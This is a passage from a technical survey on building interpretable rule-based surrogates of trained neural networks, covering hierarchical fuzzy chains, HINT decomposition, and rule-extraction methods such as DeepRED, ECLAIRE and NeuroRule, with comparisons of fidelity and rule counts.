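*Universal approximation by hierarchical fuzzy systems* (Wang, 1998) proves that chained fuzzy systems can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This does not by itself show that every network with continuous outputs has a short chain, even though a chain's (n − 1)m² rules grow only linearly with n for fixed m.

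However, m, the number of labels per variable, is not fixed. Suppose a function of ten inputs varies so much that a flat system needs an independent value in each of its 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells. A chain with three labels per variable has 81 rules. If each rule ends in a constant, the builder can adjust only 81 numbers, which cannot reproduce 59,049 independent values except in lucky cases. To have as many adjustable numbers as the flat system, the chain needs 81 labels on every variable, and it then has 9 × 81² = 59,049 rules, the same number as the flat system.

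The builder can keep the number of rules at 81 by ending each rule in a longer formula. Each formula would need about 729 coefficients to provide the same number of adjustable values, so the rules would be too long for anyone to read, even though there are few of them.

The growth can also be hidden in the precision of the intermediate variables. If x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers from 0 to 9, a first table can output 10x₁ + x₂, so that 4 and 7 become 47. A chain can pack a third and a fourth input into the same number in this way. But a later table has to distinguish 47 from 48, so it needs either very fine labels or complicated conclusions. The intermediate variable also doesn't summarise the inputs, because a reader has to turn 47 back into 4 and 7 to understand it.

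Tikk, Kóczy and Gedeon (2003), in *A survey on universal approximation and its limits in soft computing techniques*, point out that universal approximation theorems require an unlimited number of fuzzy sets or, for neural networks, of hidden units. For some types of fuzzy system, those with a bounded number of rules are "nowhere dense" in the continuous functions, meaning that near any continuous function there are others that no system within the bound can approximate closely. They also note that we need to know something about how smooth a function is to say how many rules a given accuracy requires.

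In *Approximation Capabilities of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, Zeng and Keane (2005) prove that a chain avoids exponential growth in the number of rules and parameters when the function has a "natural hierarchical structure". Such a function is, roughly, one built by nesting functions of fewer variables, as in g(x₁, h(x₂, x₃)). The saving depends on this structure, so a builder who finds it in a network has a good reason to use a chain.

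Zeng and Keane go on to cover all continuous functions with a theorem by Kolmogorov, which makes it possible to write any continuous function of n inputs as

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p ψ_qp(x_p)),

where p runs over the n inputs, q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, and every Φ and ψ is a function of a single number. With ten inputs, this means 210 inner functions, 21 intermediate sums and 21 outer functions. Every sum can depend on all ten inputs, so the formula does not divide them into small groups that a reader could consider separately.

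*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2026) builds a rule-learning system on this formula. The system learns from data and does not imitate networks. With m rules for each one-variable function, a system with n inputs needs m(2n² + 3n + 1) rules, or 693 when n = 10 and m = 3. In many of the paper's tests, it was about as accurate as a system whose rules use all the inputs, with 2% to 40% of the parameters. But m again has to rise when the function varies on a finer scale, and Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees that suitable one-variable functions exist without specifying them. Shiraishi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that having fewer rules makes their system easier to interpret as a whole.

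Another approach keeps intermediate variables out of the conditions. *Universal approximation by hierarchical fuzzy system with constraints on the fuzzy rule* (2003) describes a chain in which every IF-part mentions only original inputs, and the previous table's output appears only in the THEN-part. According to the paper, ordinary chains are hard to design because their intermediate variables often have little or no physical meaning. The new chain can still approximate any continuous function, and in a simulation it used fewer rules than a flat system to approximate a controller that balances a ball on a beam. A reader can see at once when each rule applies, but still has to work out the previous table's unnamed output to know what the rule concludes.

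Hüllermeier observed in 2017, almost twenty years after Wang's proof, that hierarchical fuzzy systems had still not been widely adopted in practice.

### The hierarchies HINT found

HINT applies the partition matrix repeatedly. It examines every group of two or three inputs, picks the group with the lowest column multiplicity, and moves it to its own table. It then splits the two resulting tables in the same way until no further split reduces their size in bits. Because it never revises an earlier choice, it can miss the smallest chain.

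Zupan and colleagues tested whether HINT could rediscover hierarchies that people had designed. CAR is a teaching model that rates cars, and NURSERY is a model that officials in Ljubljana used to rank applications to nursery schools. Experts had built both as chains of tables. The researchers used each model to generate an output for every combination of inputs, then gave HINT these cases without the hierarchy. They also used artificial problems called MONK1 and MONK2, and a small data set, LENSES, on choosing contact lenses. The row counts below follow from the number of values that Zupan gives for each variable:

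| Data set | Inputs | Rows in a complete flat table | Rows in the experts' chain | Rows in HINT's chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | 6 | 1,728 | 80 | 65 |
| NURSERY | 8 | 12,960 | 94 | 82 |
| MONK1 | 6 | 432 | – | 21 |
| MONK2 | 6 | 432 | – | 44 |
| LENSES | 4 | 24 | – | 19 |

On CAR and NURSERY, HINT recovered the experts' hierarchies almost exactly. In CAR, the experts combine the purchase price and maintenance cost into an overall price, and combine the number of doors, number of seats and boot size into comfort. HINT found the same groups, except that it first combined doors and seats and then added the boot. On these and four similar models, HINT usually classified all the remaining cases correctly when trained on more than 30% of the available cases. C4.5, a decision-tree program, never reached 100% accuracy.

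HINT saved rows by adding intermediate variables, which it gives names such as c1 and c4. Its chain for CAR has four of them and its chain for NURSERY has six, compared with three and four in the experts' chains. In the experiments with alien diets and medicines, one unfamiliar concept slowed readers more than one extra line did, so the 15 rows saved in CAR may not make up for a variable such as "doors and seats combined". Comparing a chain with the complete flat table also favours the chain, since a flat rule set can leave inputs out of its rules.

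On the MONK2 problem, HINT found a small chain that differs from the original definition, in which the output is 1 if exactly two of the six inputs have the value 1. HINT uses each input only once, so it could not express the definition in that form and instead found tables that count ones. Two tables each count the ones in a pair of inputs, a third adds these counts, a fourth counts the ones in the remaining pair, and the last checks whether the total is two. The third table's output needs four values, which match counts of zero, one, two and more than two. From 169 examples, HINT got 97.7% of all 432 cases right. The chain is easy to understand, but only once the reader recognises that its numbered labels are counts.

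The smallest chain can also be the hardest to understand. EMPLOY2, an expert model for selecting job candidates, has nine inputs. HINT's chain for it took 108.3 bits, compared with 160.0 for the experts' chain. This 32% reduction was the largest among the six expert models, but the chain was also the one that least resembled the original. It put managerial ability and health in the same table, and Zupan comments that together they don't form an easily understood concept. In such cases, Zupan recommends letting a person choose the splits, even if the result is larger.

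These tests favour HINT in two ways. First, the expert models were already chains, so a small chain was certain to exist. Zupan and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy results may be biased because they mostly chose problems where they expected HINT to find a hierarchy. Second, the intermediate variables were easier to interpret because one of the researchers, Marko Bohanec, had helped to develop the expert models and could compare HINT's variables with them, whereas the auditor of a neural network has no original hierarchy to consult.

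The evidence from ordinary data is weaker. On LENSES, HINT replaced 24 rows with 19. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from C4.5's on LENSES or on SHUTTLE, a data set on when to land a spacecraft automatically. Zupan suggests that both data sets may lack a structure that decomposition can use. In *Induction of Concept Hierarchies from Noisy Data*, Zupan, Bratko and colleagues later used several data sets from a public repository to test a version of HINT designed to handle errors in the data. C4.5 was slightly but not significantly more accurate. The researchers had no experts in those subjects, so they could not judge whether the intermediate variables meant anything.

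The experiment most like an audit used a system of equations that predicts whether a damaged nerve fibre conducts a signal. Like a neural network, this model can be queried but is hard to read. Zupan drew 3,000 random samples from it and divided each of its six inputs into five intervals, which left 2,543 distinct cases. Of the 20 ways to choose three inputs for a first table, the best needed 12 output values and the worst needed 20. After further splits, there were four tables with 125, 25, 184 and 65 rows, 399 in all.

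J. A. Halter, an expert on the model, found the intermediate variables physiologically meaningful. One combined the sodium and potassium channels with leakage, which together determine how much current the fibre can supply, and another described the fibre's insulating sheath. The intermediate variables had 12, 16 and 13 values, and one table had 184 rows. This summary is useful to a physiologist with time to study it, but it is far larger than anything in the reading experiments.

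### Looking for a small chain in a network

A builder who can run the network can fill in any cell of the partition matrix, and so can test splits before extracting any rules. To test a pair of inputs, the builder sets the other inputs to a random combination of labels, runs the network on every combination of the pair's labels, and records the outputs as one row of the matrix. After many rows, the builder counts the distinct columns. With ten inputs and three labels each, testing all 45 pairs on 1,000 rows takes 405,000 runs, a modest amount of computation for most networks.

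If two columns differ in even one row, they are incompatible, and further rows cannot change that, but they can reveal differences between columns that match so far. Finding three different columns therefore proves only that the pair needs at least three values for an exact copy, while finding nine is enough to prove that it needs all nine. The nerve-fibre data covered 2,543 of 15,625 possible combinations, about 16%, so the true function could need more than the 12 values that Zupan found.

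Testing only pairs of inputs can miss larger groups that need few values. In the nerve-fibre model, every pair among the two channel inputs and leakage needed all 25 values, but the three inputs together needed only 12 values for their 125 combinations. With ten inputs there are 120 groups of three, and testing each on 1,000 rows takes about 3.2 million runs.

If every group needs nearly as many values as it has combinations, the builder may still find a small chain by accepting some errors. The later version of HINT, for example, merges the two columns whose merger gives the lowest estimated error, even if they sometimes disagree, and stops when another merger would raise that error. In an example with four columns and contradictory data, the estimated error fell from 0.404 to 0.363 and then 0.357 as the columns were reduced to two. Merging the last two would have raised it to 0.401. A network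 always gives the same answer to the same input, so the builder of its surrogate has no such contradictions to remove, and would instead merge columns for as long as fidelity stayed acceptable.

The tolerance can change which inputs the chain uses. In MONK3, an artificial problem with some wrong labels, Zupan and colleagues varied a setting that controls how HINT estimates errors. At 0.4, the chain was right on all 432 test cases. At 0.2, it included an irrelevant input and was wrong on 4.6% of them. At 0.7, it omitted a relevant input and was wrong on 2.8%. Such a mistake could reverse an auditor's conclusion about whether a network uses a protected characteristic. The builder should therefore repeat the search with several tolerances. If an input appears in some of the resulting chains but not others, the builder should check it directly on the network.

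The choice of intervals can also hide a structure. If the network adds wages and benefits, but the builder divides each into low, medium and high, two people with the same labels can have different totals and receive different answers. The partition matrix then depends on which wage and benefit the builder uses to represent each label. Zupan's team chose the nerve-fibre intervals with a search algorithm that minimised classification errors, and the resulting table misclassified only seven of the original samples. A builder should measure how much information is lost in the labelling before splitting the inputs, because no chain built from the labels can recover it.

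The builder can also check whether the chain's size settles as the number of cases grows. With few cases, the matrix has many gaps, so almost any columns seem compatible and even a function without structure appears to have a small chain. As HINT received more cases, the total size in bits settled for MONK1 and MONK2 but not for LENSES and SHUTTLE. If a network's best chain keeps growing as the builder adds queries, its small size at the start probably resulted from missing data. The builder should then consider auditing a narrower range of inputs or using another kind of surrogate.

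## Extracting the rules from a trained network

A builder who knows which inputs belong together still has to write the rules. That means deciding whether to treat the network as a black box or use the values of its hidden units, whether to keep intermediate variables or flatten the rules so that they refer only to the original inputs, and which inputs to run through the network. The best-known methods for deep networks all flatten the rules, so they don't test whether rules chained through intermediate variables work.

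### Black boxes and hidden layers

Black-box extraction, as in TREPAN, needs only the network's outputs, so an auditor can use it even if the network's owner refuses to reveal the weights. Researchers call black-box methods "pedagogical" and methods that also use the values of hidden units "decompositional".

In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) argue for using hidden units because each layer of a trained network describes the input in a new way, and a later layer may separate the classes more cleanly than the raw inputs do. They also mention hybrid methods, but these either assume a single hidden layer or require control over training, which the auditor of a finished network doesn't have.

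A very small example shows how extraction through hidden layers works. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. Their program works backwards from the output:

1. It records the values of the last hidden layer for every training case and grows a decision tree that predicts the output from them. One test is enough: the output is 0 if the first unit's value is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
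2. It treats this test as a new yes-or-no output and predicts it from the layer before. The test is true if the value of one particular unit is at most 0.223 or greater than 0.746.
3. It predicts these two new tests from the inputs. The first is true if both inputs are 0, and the second if both are 1.

The result is a chained rule system with six rules and three intermediate variables, each of which is a test on a hidden unit. A reader can't tell from the number −0.372 that the first test checks whether the two inputs are equal, and has to trace the rules back to the inputs to find out. Flattening the system leaves three rules: the output is 0 if both inputs are 0, 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. The flat version is shorter and clearer here, but flattening a larger network's rules can increase their number enormously.

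### Why substitution multiplies the rules

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published DeepRED in 2016. It extends CRED, a 2001 method for networks with one hidden layer. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes DeepRED as a divide-and-conquer method that explains each layer in terms of the previous one and then merges the results. For each class, DeepRED grows a tree from the last hidden layer, as in the XOR example, and converts the tree to rules. It then grows a tree for each test on a hidden unit in those rules and replaces the test with the resulting rules about the previous layer. It repeats this until the rules refer only to the original inputs, so it removes the intermediate variables during extraction. According to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), DeepRED also prunes unimportant inputs.

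The number of rules grows during the replacement. Suppose a rule has two terms, each true in three situations. The rule's condition becomes (p₁ or p₂ or p₃) and (q₁ or q₂ or q₃). An ordinary IF-THEN rule joins its conditions only with "and", so the program needs a separate rule for each of the nine pairs, from "p₁ and q₁" to "p₃ and q₃". In general, replacing each of k terms in a rule with r rules gives rᵏ rules.

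The growth accelerates with depth because the new rules are longer and so have more terms to replace. The following table starts with one rule of two terms and replaces every term with three rules of two terms each. A network with three hidden layers needs three rounds of replacement. The last two columns show what happens if the program keeps the intermediate tests instead of flattening them.

| Replacements | Flattened rules | Conditions per flattened rule | Rules in the chain | Intermediate variables in the chain |
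|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 729 | 8 | 43 | 14 |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 16 | 259 | 86 |

These are upper limits, because a program can delete contradictory combinations and the same test may appear in several rules. Even so, the difference between 4.8 million rules and 259 is the best argument for keeping intermediate variables. But a reader of the chain would have to learn up to 86 unnamed tests on hidden units, and the reading experiments used at most five new terms.

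REM-D, by Shams and colleagues, improves on DeepRED by growing its trees with C5.0, the successor to C4.5, and by substituting each set of rules as soon as it extracts them, which saves memory. It still substitutes rules term by term, so the number of rules can grow exponentially.

### How ECLAIRE replaces whole premises

ECLAIRE, the method that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the multiplication by replacing a rule's entire IF-part, or premise, at once:

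1. For each hidden layer, it grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's values, and converts the tree to rules.
2. For each of these rules, it marks every training case according to whether the whole premise is true.
3. It grows a tree that predicts this mark from the original inputs.
4. Each path in the tree that ends in "true" becomes a rule with the original rule's conclusion.

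If a premise has four terms and each is true in three situations, DeepRED and REM-D produce up to 3⁴ = 81 rules. ECLAIRE grows a single tree for the whole premise and adds only three rules if that tree has three "true" paths. For two premises with N₁ and N₂ such paths, ECLAIRE produces N₁ + N₂ rules, whereas the older methods produce up to N₁ × N₂ rules for a single premise with two terms that are true in N₁ and N₂ situations.

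ECLAIRE also goes directly from each hidden layer to the inputs, so its rules involve only two approximations, however deep the network is. In DeepRED and REM-D, each layer adds another approximation to the errors of the last. ECLAIRE handles the layers separately, so it can process them in parallel. With C5.0, its running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training cases, and m the largest number of units in a layer. ECLAIRE combines the rules from all the layers into one flat set and predicts the class with the most votes.

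Keeping intermediate variables would not shorten ECLAIRE's output. If a layer yields R rules and each premise expands into r rules about the inputs, the flattened set has R × r rules, while a chained set would have R × r + R. Chaining saves rules only if several later rules use the same intermediate variable, but ECLAIRE gives each premise its own tree. The flattened rules don't show how the layers depend on each other, and *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise notes that they do not reveal the network's topology.

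### The comparison of 2021

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the three methods on six tasks, with networks of two to five hidden layers. As a black-box baseline, they ran C5.0 on the network's answers. The XOR task has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether each of the first two is above 0.5. Two tasks classify breast tumours from about 1,000 measurements of gene activity, MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and Letters is the recognition of 26 capital letters. Each cell gives the average fidelity and the average number of rules over five divisions of the data:

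| Task | Black box | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 | 88.2%, 3,337 | 91.4%, 87 |
| Tumour receptor type | 93.0%, 22 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 92.3%, 1,573 | 94.7%, 48 |
| Tumour tissue type | 89.3%, 13 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 71 | 89.4%, 30 |
| MAGIC | 85.4%, 58 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 81.1%, 3,617 | 87.4%, 396 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1%, 151 | 86.4%, 263 | 87.3%, 1,183 | 94.6%, 1,485 |
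| Letters | 60.3%, 468 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 4.0%, 13,144 | 55.7%, 1,219 |

ECLAIRE was better than the two older methods on nearly every measure, although on MiniBooNE it produced more rules than either. DeepRED and REM-D often failed to finish within the six hours allowed, so the researchers had to prune these methods' trees heavily on the larger tasks, which explains their low fidelity there. The size of their rule sets was also unpredictable. On XOR, the number of rules REM-D produced had a standard deviation of 6,281, almost twice its mean, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the way the older methods combine rules, because if a slightly different sample produces a few more rules for one term, that difference multiplies through all the combinations.

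The comparison with the black-box baseline is less clear. On XOR, the baseline found no rules and returned a single default answer. C5.0 grows a decision tree by choosing one test at a time, and no single test helps to predict the XOR label. If it splits the cases by whether the first input is above 0.5, for example, half the cases on each side are still 1. C5.0 therefore never made a first split. ECLAIRE succeeded because the network had already combined the two inputs in its hidden layers.

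This failure comes from how trees grow, not from black-box access. A builder who tests pairs of inputs, as in the search for a small chain, would see that only the first two matter, and that they matter together. Four rules with two conditions each would then describe the task, compared with ECLAIRE's 87. DeepRED's and REM-D's rules also relied heavily on the eight irrelevant inputs, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the network uses them.

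On the other five tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most 2 percentage points higher than the black-box method's, and on Letters it was lower. ECLAIRE also needed 2 to 10 times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it gained half a percentage point of fidelity but needed over 1,300 more rules and took 49 minutes instead of 87 seconds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues could roughly halve the number of MiniBooNE rules by using half the training data, losing less than half a point of fidelity, but ECLAIRE would still need about five times as many rules as the black-box method.

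The choice of tree-growing program can matter more than access to the hidden layers. On Letters, replacing C5.0 with CART raised the black-box method's fidelity from 60.3% to 85.2%, with 1,094 rules. ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 85.3%, with 3,706 rules. Giving ECLAIRE the original inputs as an extra layer raised its fidelity to 88.8%, with 4,800 rules.

The results look better than they are for two reasons. The researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the one that did best on the test data. In the task on tumour tissue, 91.3% of the tumours belonged to one class, so always predicting that class would have matched the true labels more often than any of the extracted rule sets did.

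### NeuroRule: searching for short rules

Recent work has made black-box surrogates much shorter. NeuroRule, which Kodavanti and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 candidate rule sets and improves them over 200 generations. It recombines the better ones and makes random changes, such as moving a threshold, deleting a condition or adding a rule. A condition can compare an input with a threshold or another input, and can multiply an input by a constant or raise it to a power. Each rule that applies to a case adds a weight to the rule's class, and the surrogate predicts the class with the largest total. A default rule covers cases where no other rule applies.

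The basic version only maximises agreement with the network on the training cases. A second version also minimises the total number of conditions. It keeps a range of rule sets for which no other candidate is both shorter and more faithful, so users don't have to decide in advance how much fidelity an extra condition must add. Kodavanti and colleagues then reported the most accurate rule set from each run.

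They tested three medical data sets, training the network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. The ranges below cover these three versions, and the accuracies refer to new cases from the same middle range:

| | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions, agreement only | 39–73 | 75–132 | 101–197 |
| Conditions, agreement and brevity | 1.5–2.5 | 5.1–7.0 | 5.8–13.9 |
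| Accuracy of network | 92.5–100% | 88.0–90.2% | 72.6–74.9% |
| Accuracy of rules, agreement only | 89.9–94.7% | 87.6–90.0% | 71.2–72.1% |
| Accuracy of rules, agreement and brevity | 91.8–96.1% | 86.8–89.3% | 71.3–72.4% |
| Accuracy of rules without the original data | 82.4–92.7% | 83.3–84.9% | 69.1–71.1% |

Rewarding shorter rule sets removed most of the conditions with almost no loss of accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that without this reward, the search adds complicated rules to cover individual outliers. The shorter rule sets would all meet almost any size limit, and none needed a chain.

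But these figures are the rules' accuracy against the true diagnoses, not their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network. On the breast cancer data with the 80% range, the network's accuracy was 100%, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their fidelity. The rules used an average of 1.5 conditions, which is an impressive summary of a network with hundreds of weights, but they disagree with the network in the other 5.3% of cases.

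In the other cases, the accuracies only loosely constrain fidelity. With two classes, a network with accuracy a and a surrogate with accuracy b agree on between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b| of the cases. For diabetes with the 80% range, the network scored 74.9% and the short rules 72.4%, so their agreement could be from 47.3% to 97.5%. The search already calculates agreement on the training cases, so reporting it on new ones would have taken little extra work.

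### Which inputs to query

The choice of queries affects how accurate NeuroRule's rules are. Hospitals often can't share patient records, so Kodavanti and colleagues also generated artificial patients. They drew each input at random between its smallest and largest value, ran the network on as many artificial patients as there were real ones in the original data set, and evolved rules to match its answers. These rules were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate than rules evolved on real patients. The runs rewarded rules only for agreeing with the network, and the paper doesn't report how many conditions the rules had, so it is unknown whether equally short rules would have worked.

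Drawing each input separately produces unrealistic patients, such as people whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than their systolic pressure. With ten inputs, only about one artificial patient in 1,000 also has every value in the middle half of its range, where most real patients may be. The network's outputs elsewhere can be erratic because it was trained on few or no cases there. Kodavanti and colleagues think the search used its few rules to imitate these outputs.

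Whether that is a failure depends on the audit. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats typical patients should query it on real records or on artificial ones that preserve the relationships between inputs. If real records aren't available, the network's owner may be able to provide typical combinations of inputs without identifying any patient. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour may care about the erratic regions, and will also have to measure fidelity on inputs unlike the test data. A single short rule set is unlikely to serve both purposes.

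### Fitting a chained fuzzy system

None of these methods produces a chain of small fuzzy tables. A flat fuzzy table is not hard to obtain from a network. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) mentions observing a network's inputs and outputs as a common way to extract fuzzy rules. For each combination of labels, the builder can average the network's outputs over the inputs that fit that combination. In a chain, this works only for the last table, because the correct values of the first table's output, y₁, are unknown.

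One solution is to use the final output as the target for every table. Wang (2018), in *Fast Training Algorithms for Deep Convolutional Fuzzy Systems*, fits a chain in this way, one layer at a time. Each table in the first layer sees only a few inputs and tries to predict the final output from them. The conclusion of each rule is

c = Σ wₖyₖ / Σ wₖ,

where yₖ is the final output for case k and wₖ is the degree to which the case satisfies the rule's conditions. Each case contributes only to the rule that fits it best. If no case fits a rule, its conclusion is the average of the conclusions of neighbouring rules. Wang then freezes the first layer, runs all the cases through it, and uses the results as inputs for the second layer, whose tables again try to predict the final output. The procedure needs only one pass through the data for each layer.

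Wang applied this method to an artificial time series and the Hong Kong stock index, not to a trained network. But a surrogate builder could use a network's outputs as the yₖ without changing anything else. The method also gives every intermediate variable a rough meaning. For example, y₁ is the best guess at the final output from only the first few inputs. This is less informative than a named quantity, but it is more than a reader usually knows about a learned feature.

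Layer-by-layer fitting can miss useful intermediate variables that don't predict the output on their own. For example, it can't find the nine-table chain for the parity of ten inputs. Whatever the first two inputs are, the final output is 1 in half of all cases, so every rule in the first table outputs 0.5. The next table then receives no information about those inputs, and the finished chain outputs 0.5 in every case. C5.0 fails to learn XOR for the same reason.

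Wang's chains are also large. One example has 11 inputs and 25 tables, each with three inputs and 20 labels per input, for a total of 25 × 20³ = 200,000 rules. There were only about 2,000 training cases, so at least three-quarters of the rules in each table have conclusions copied or averaged from neighbouring rules. Wang argues that such a system is easy to correct because a single rule in each table is mainly responsible for any one output. An engineer who finds a bad output could look up those rules and change them. In this chain, the engineer would have to read 25 rules with 75 conditions in total, and any change to a rule would also affect every other case that uses it.

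Another option is to adjust all the tables at once by gradient descent, as in training a neural network. *KANFIS* (Yong, Pei and colleagues, 2026) does this with fuzzy rules that add the degrees to which the inputs satisfy their labels instead of multiplying them, so the number of rules grows only linearly with the number of inputs. On a breast cancer data set, the system matched an ordinary neural network's accuracy of 99.1%. The layers can be stacked, but the values passed between them are unnamed sums.

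Pruning a flat system may make a chain unnecessary. In *A Dynamic Fuzzy Rule and Attribute Management Framework for Fuzzy Inference Systems*, Liu, Ma and Lai (2025) attach a weight to every rule and to every input within a rule, remove those whose weights stay low, and add a rule where errors remain high. They reached nine rules on a household energy use data set with 27 variables, for which a complete table with only two labels per variable would have more than 100 million rules. Like Yong and colleagues, they fitted their system to data, not to a network.

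### A chain that nobody could debug

A genetic algorithm can also fit a chain, since it requires only a measure of how good the final outputs are. It treats the numbers in all the tables as one list and searches for values that produce good outputs. Henry and Cohen (2025), in *Comparative of Genetic Fuzzy regression techniques for aero-acoustic phenomenons*, tried this on 1,503 measurements of the noise an airfoil (a wing section) makes in wind. The five inputs include sound frequency, wind speed and the airfoil's angle. Their system was again a model of data, not a surrogate of a network.

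Their flat system has five inputs with five labels each, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 rules. Each rule ends in a linear formula with six coefficients, and each of the 25 fuzzy sets needs three numbers, so the system has 3,125 × 6 + 25 × 3 = 18,825 parameters. Its predictions followed the measurements fairly well even though the search was short, with a population of 50 over 100 generations.

The chain, which they call a cascade, was supposed to achieve this with fewer rules. They tried four versions:

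| Labels per input | Rules end in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a constant | almost flat predictions that follow only the general trend |
| 5 | a constant | still mostly flat, with some predictions of zero on the test data |
| 3 | a linear formula | more variation, but still a poor fit |
| 5 | a linear formula | a trend line or zeros |

Henry and Cohen also changed the measure of success and the way the algorithm encodes the tables, but neither change solved the problem. They blame the data, in which several inputs take only a few distinct values. They also report that the chain was almost impossible to repair because the intermediate variables have no physical meaning. When a prediction was wrong, they could not tell which table was responsible.

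A third system worked better. Henry and Cohen grouped the measurements into 15 clusters and wrote one rule for each. A measurement can belong to several clusters to different degrees, and each rule applies more strongly the more the measurement belongs to its cluster. The rules have six coefficients each, so they take 90 numbers instead of 18,825, plus 75 for the positions of the cluster centres. The predictions were good, although Henry and Cohen expect the flat system to be more accurate with enough training time. There are few rules, but their conditions are harder to read than "wind speed is high", because each condition is that a measurement is close to a certain point in five dimensions.

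This is one data set, with results in plots and no table of errors, so it doesn't prove that chains fail in general. The cause may have been the search rather than the structure. Genetic algorithms have particular difficulty with chains because two equally good chains can use the labels of an intermediate variable in opposite ways. If the algorithm combines the first table of one with the second table of the other, the result will be bad.

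The builder of a surrogate has an advantage over Henry and Cohen in finding such faults, because the builder can run the network on any input. Suppose the first table gives the same y₁ for two combinations of its inputs. The builder can run the network to compare their columns in the partition matrix. If the columns differ, the first table has wrongly merged two situations, and if they always match, the fault lies elsewhere. This test can locate an error even when nobody understands what y₁ means. But it finds only differences between the chain and the network, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether the network's own behaviour is sensible.

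### Chains fitted to trained networks

Very few studies seem to fit a chained rule system to a trained network and report both the system's size and its fidelity, and apparently none do so with chained fuzzy tables. Two recent methods come close.

The first is Trieu and Son's program, which keeps its intermediate tests. On the ten-input XOR task, using networks with one hidden layer, its rules were up to 94.0% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the network. On a harder version, where the label is the parity of three inputs, the best result was 83.4%, compared with 91.9%. Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing these accuracies, not by checking whether the rules and the network agree on each case. By the same calculation as for NeuroRule, the two agree on between 90.3% and 97.7% of cases in the first task and between 75.3% and 91.5% in the second.

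They give no rule counts, but note that the number of rules grows in proportion to the network's size and that people may find the program hard to inspect. They recommend it for other purposes, such as finding out which hidden units matter. In one network with 128 hidden units, only a few had much effect on the rules. A new network with ten units was just as accurate, at 92.1%, and the rules extracted from it reached 82.8%. This suggests that a builder who can retrain the network should first look for a smaller one that does the same job.

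The second method, LogicXGNN (Geng and colleagues, 2026), extracts rules from networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links. One set of rules predicts the class from intermediate variables, which describe the shape of a node's surroundings and whether certain values inside the network exceed a threshold. Each intermediate variable has its own decision tree, which explains it in terms of the original inputs.

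Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, tested LogicXGNN against their own method, AXSGC, on three collections of scientific papers linked by citations:

| Data set | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.6% | 318 | 90.7% | 77 |
| Citeseer | 76.6% | 445 | 83.5% | 72 |
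| PubMed | 69.7% | 153 | 99.9% | 31 |

LogicXGNN does poorly here, but Geng and colleagues designed it to classify whole graphs, whereas Cavalcante and Rocha used it to classify single nodes. It is also unclear whether the rule counts include the trees that explain the intermediate variables. If they don't, the counts understate how much a reader has to read to understand the rules.

AXSGC has better figures, but its rules use variables computed from the network's own answer, which is a serious limitation. For each paper, it finds a minimal set of words, in the paper or in those linked to it, that guarantees the network's answer. A decision tree then predicts the answer from which words are in this set and how many links away they are. Finding the set requires the network's answer, since different answers have different guarantees. The intermediate variables can therefore carry information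 about the answer that would be harder to get from the inputs alone, and nobody can apply the rules to a new paper without first running the network. The networks were also unusually simple, with no nonlinear hidden layers, so each class score was a weighted sum of the inputs.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. A builder could take one trained network, fit a chain and a flat rule set to its answers on the same queries, and limit both to the same total number of conditions. The flat set should come from a method that rewards brevity, such as NeuroRule, rather than being a complete table. Testing both on new inputs would show whether the chain, which requires its reader to learn intermediate variables, has higher fidelity than the flat set.

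## Testing whether each table can be read on its own

A chain of small tables saves the reader work only if the reader can understand one table without going back through the others. Magdalena (2019), in *Semantic interpretability in hierarchical fuzzy systems*, argues that this requires the intermediate variables to have a meaning. If they don't, the chain has fewer rules but is no easier to interpret.

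### How 27 rules turn back into 81

In a parallel chain with four inputs and three labels per variable, the last table combines y₁ (from x₁ and x₂) with y₂ (from x₃ and x₄). One of the chain's 27 rules might be IF y₁ is low AND y₂ is high THEN the risk is high. A reader who doesn't know what y₁ and y₂ measure has to look up which inputs make y₁ low and which make y₂ high.

Suppose three of the nine rules in the first table conclude "low", four "medium" and two "high", and the corresponding counts in the second table are two, five and two. Substituting the definitions into the rule above gives 3 × 2 = 6 rules, each with four conditions. Doing this for all nine rules in the last table gives (3 + 4 + 2) × (2 + 5 + 2) = 81 rules, as many as in the flat system. The total is the same however the labels are distributed, because each of the first two tables has nine rules. A serial chain also expands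 to 81 rules.

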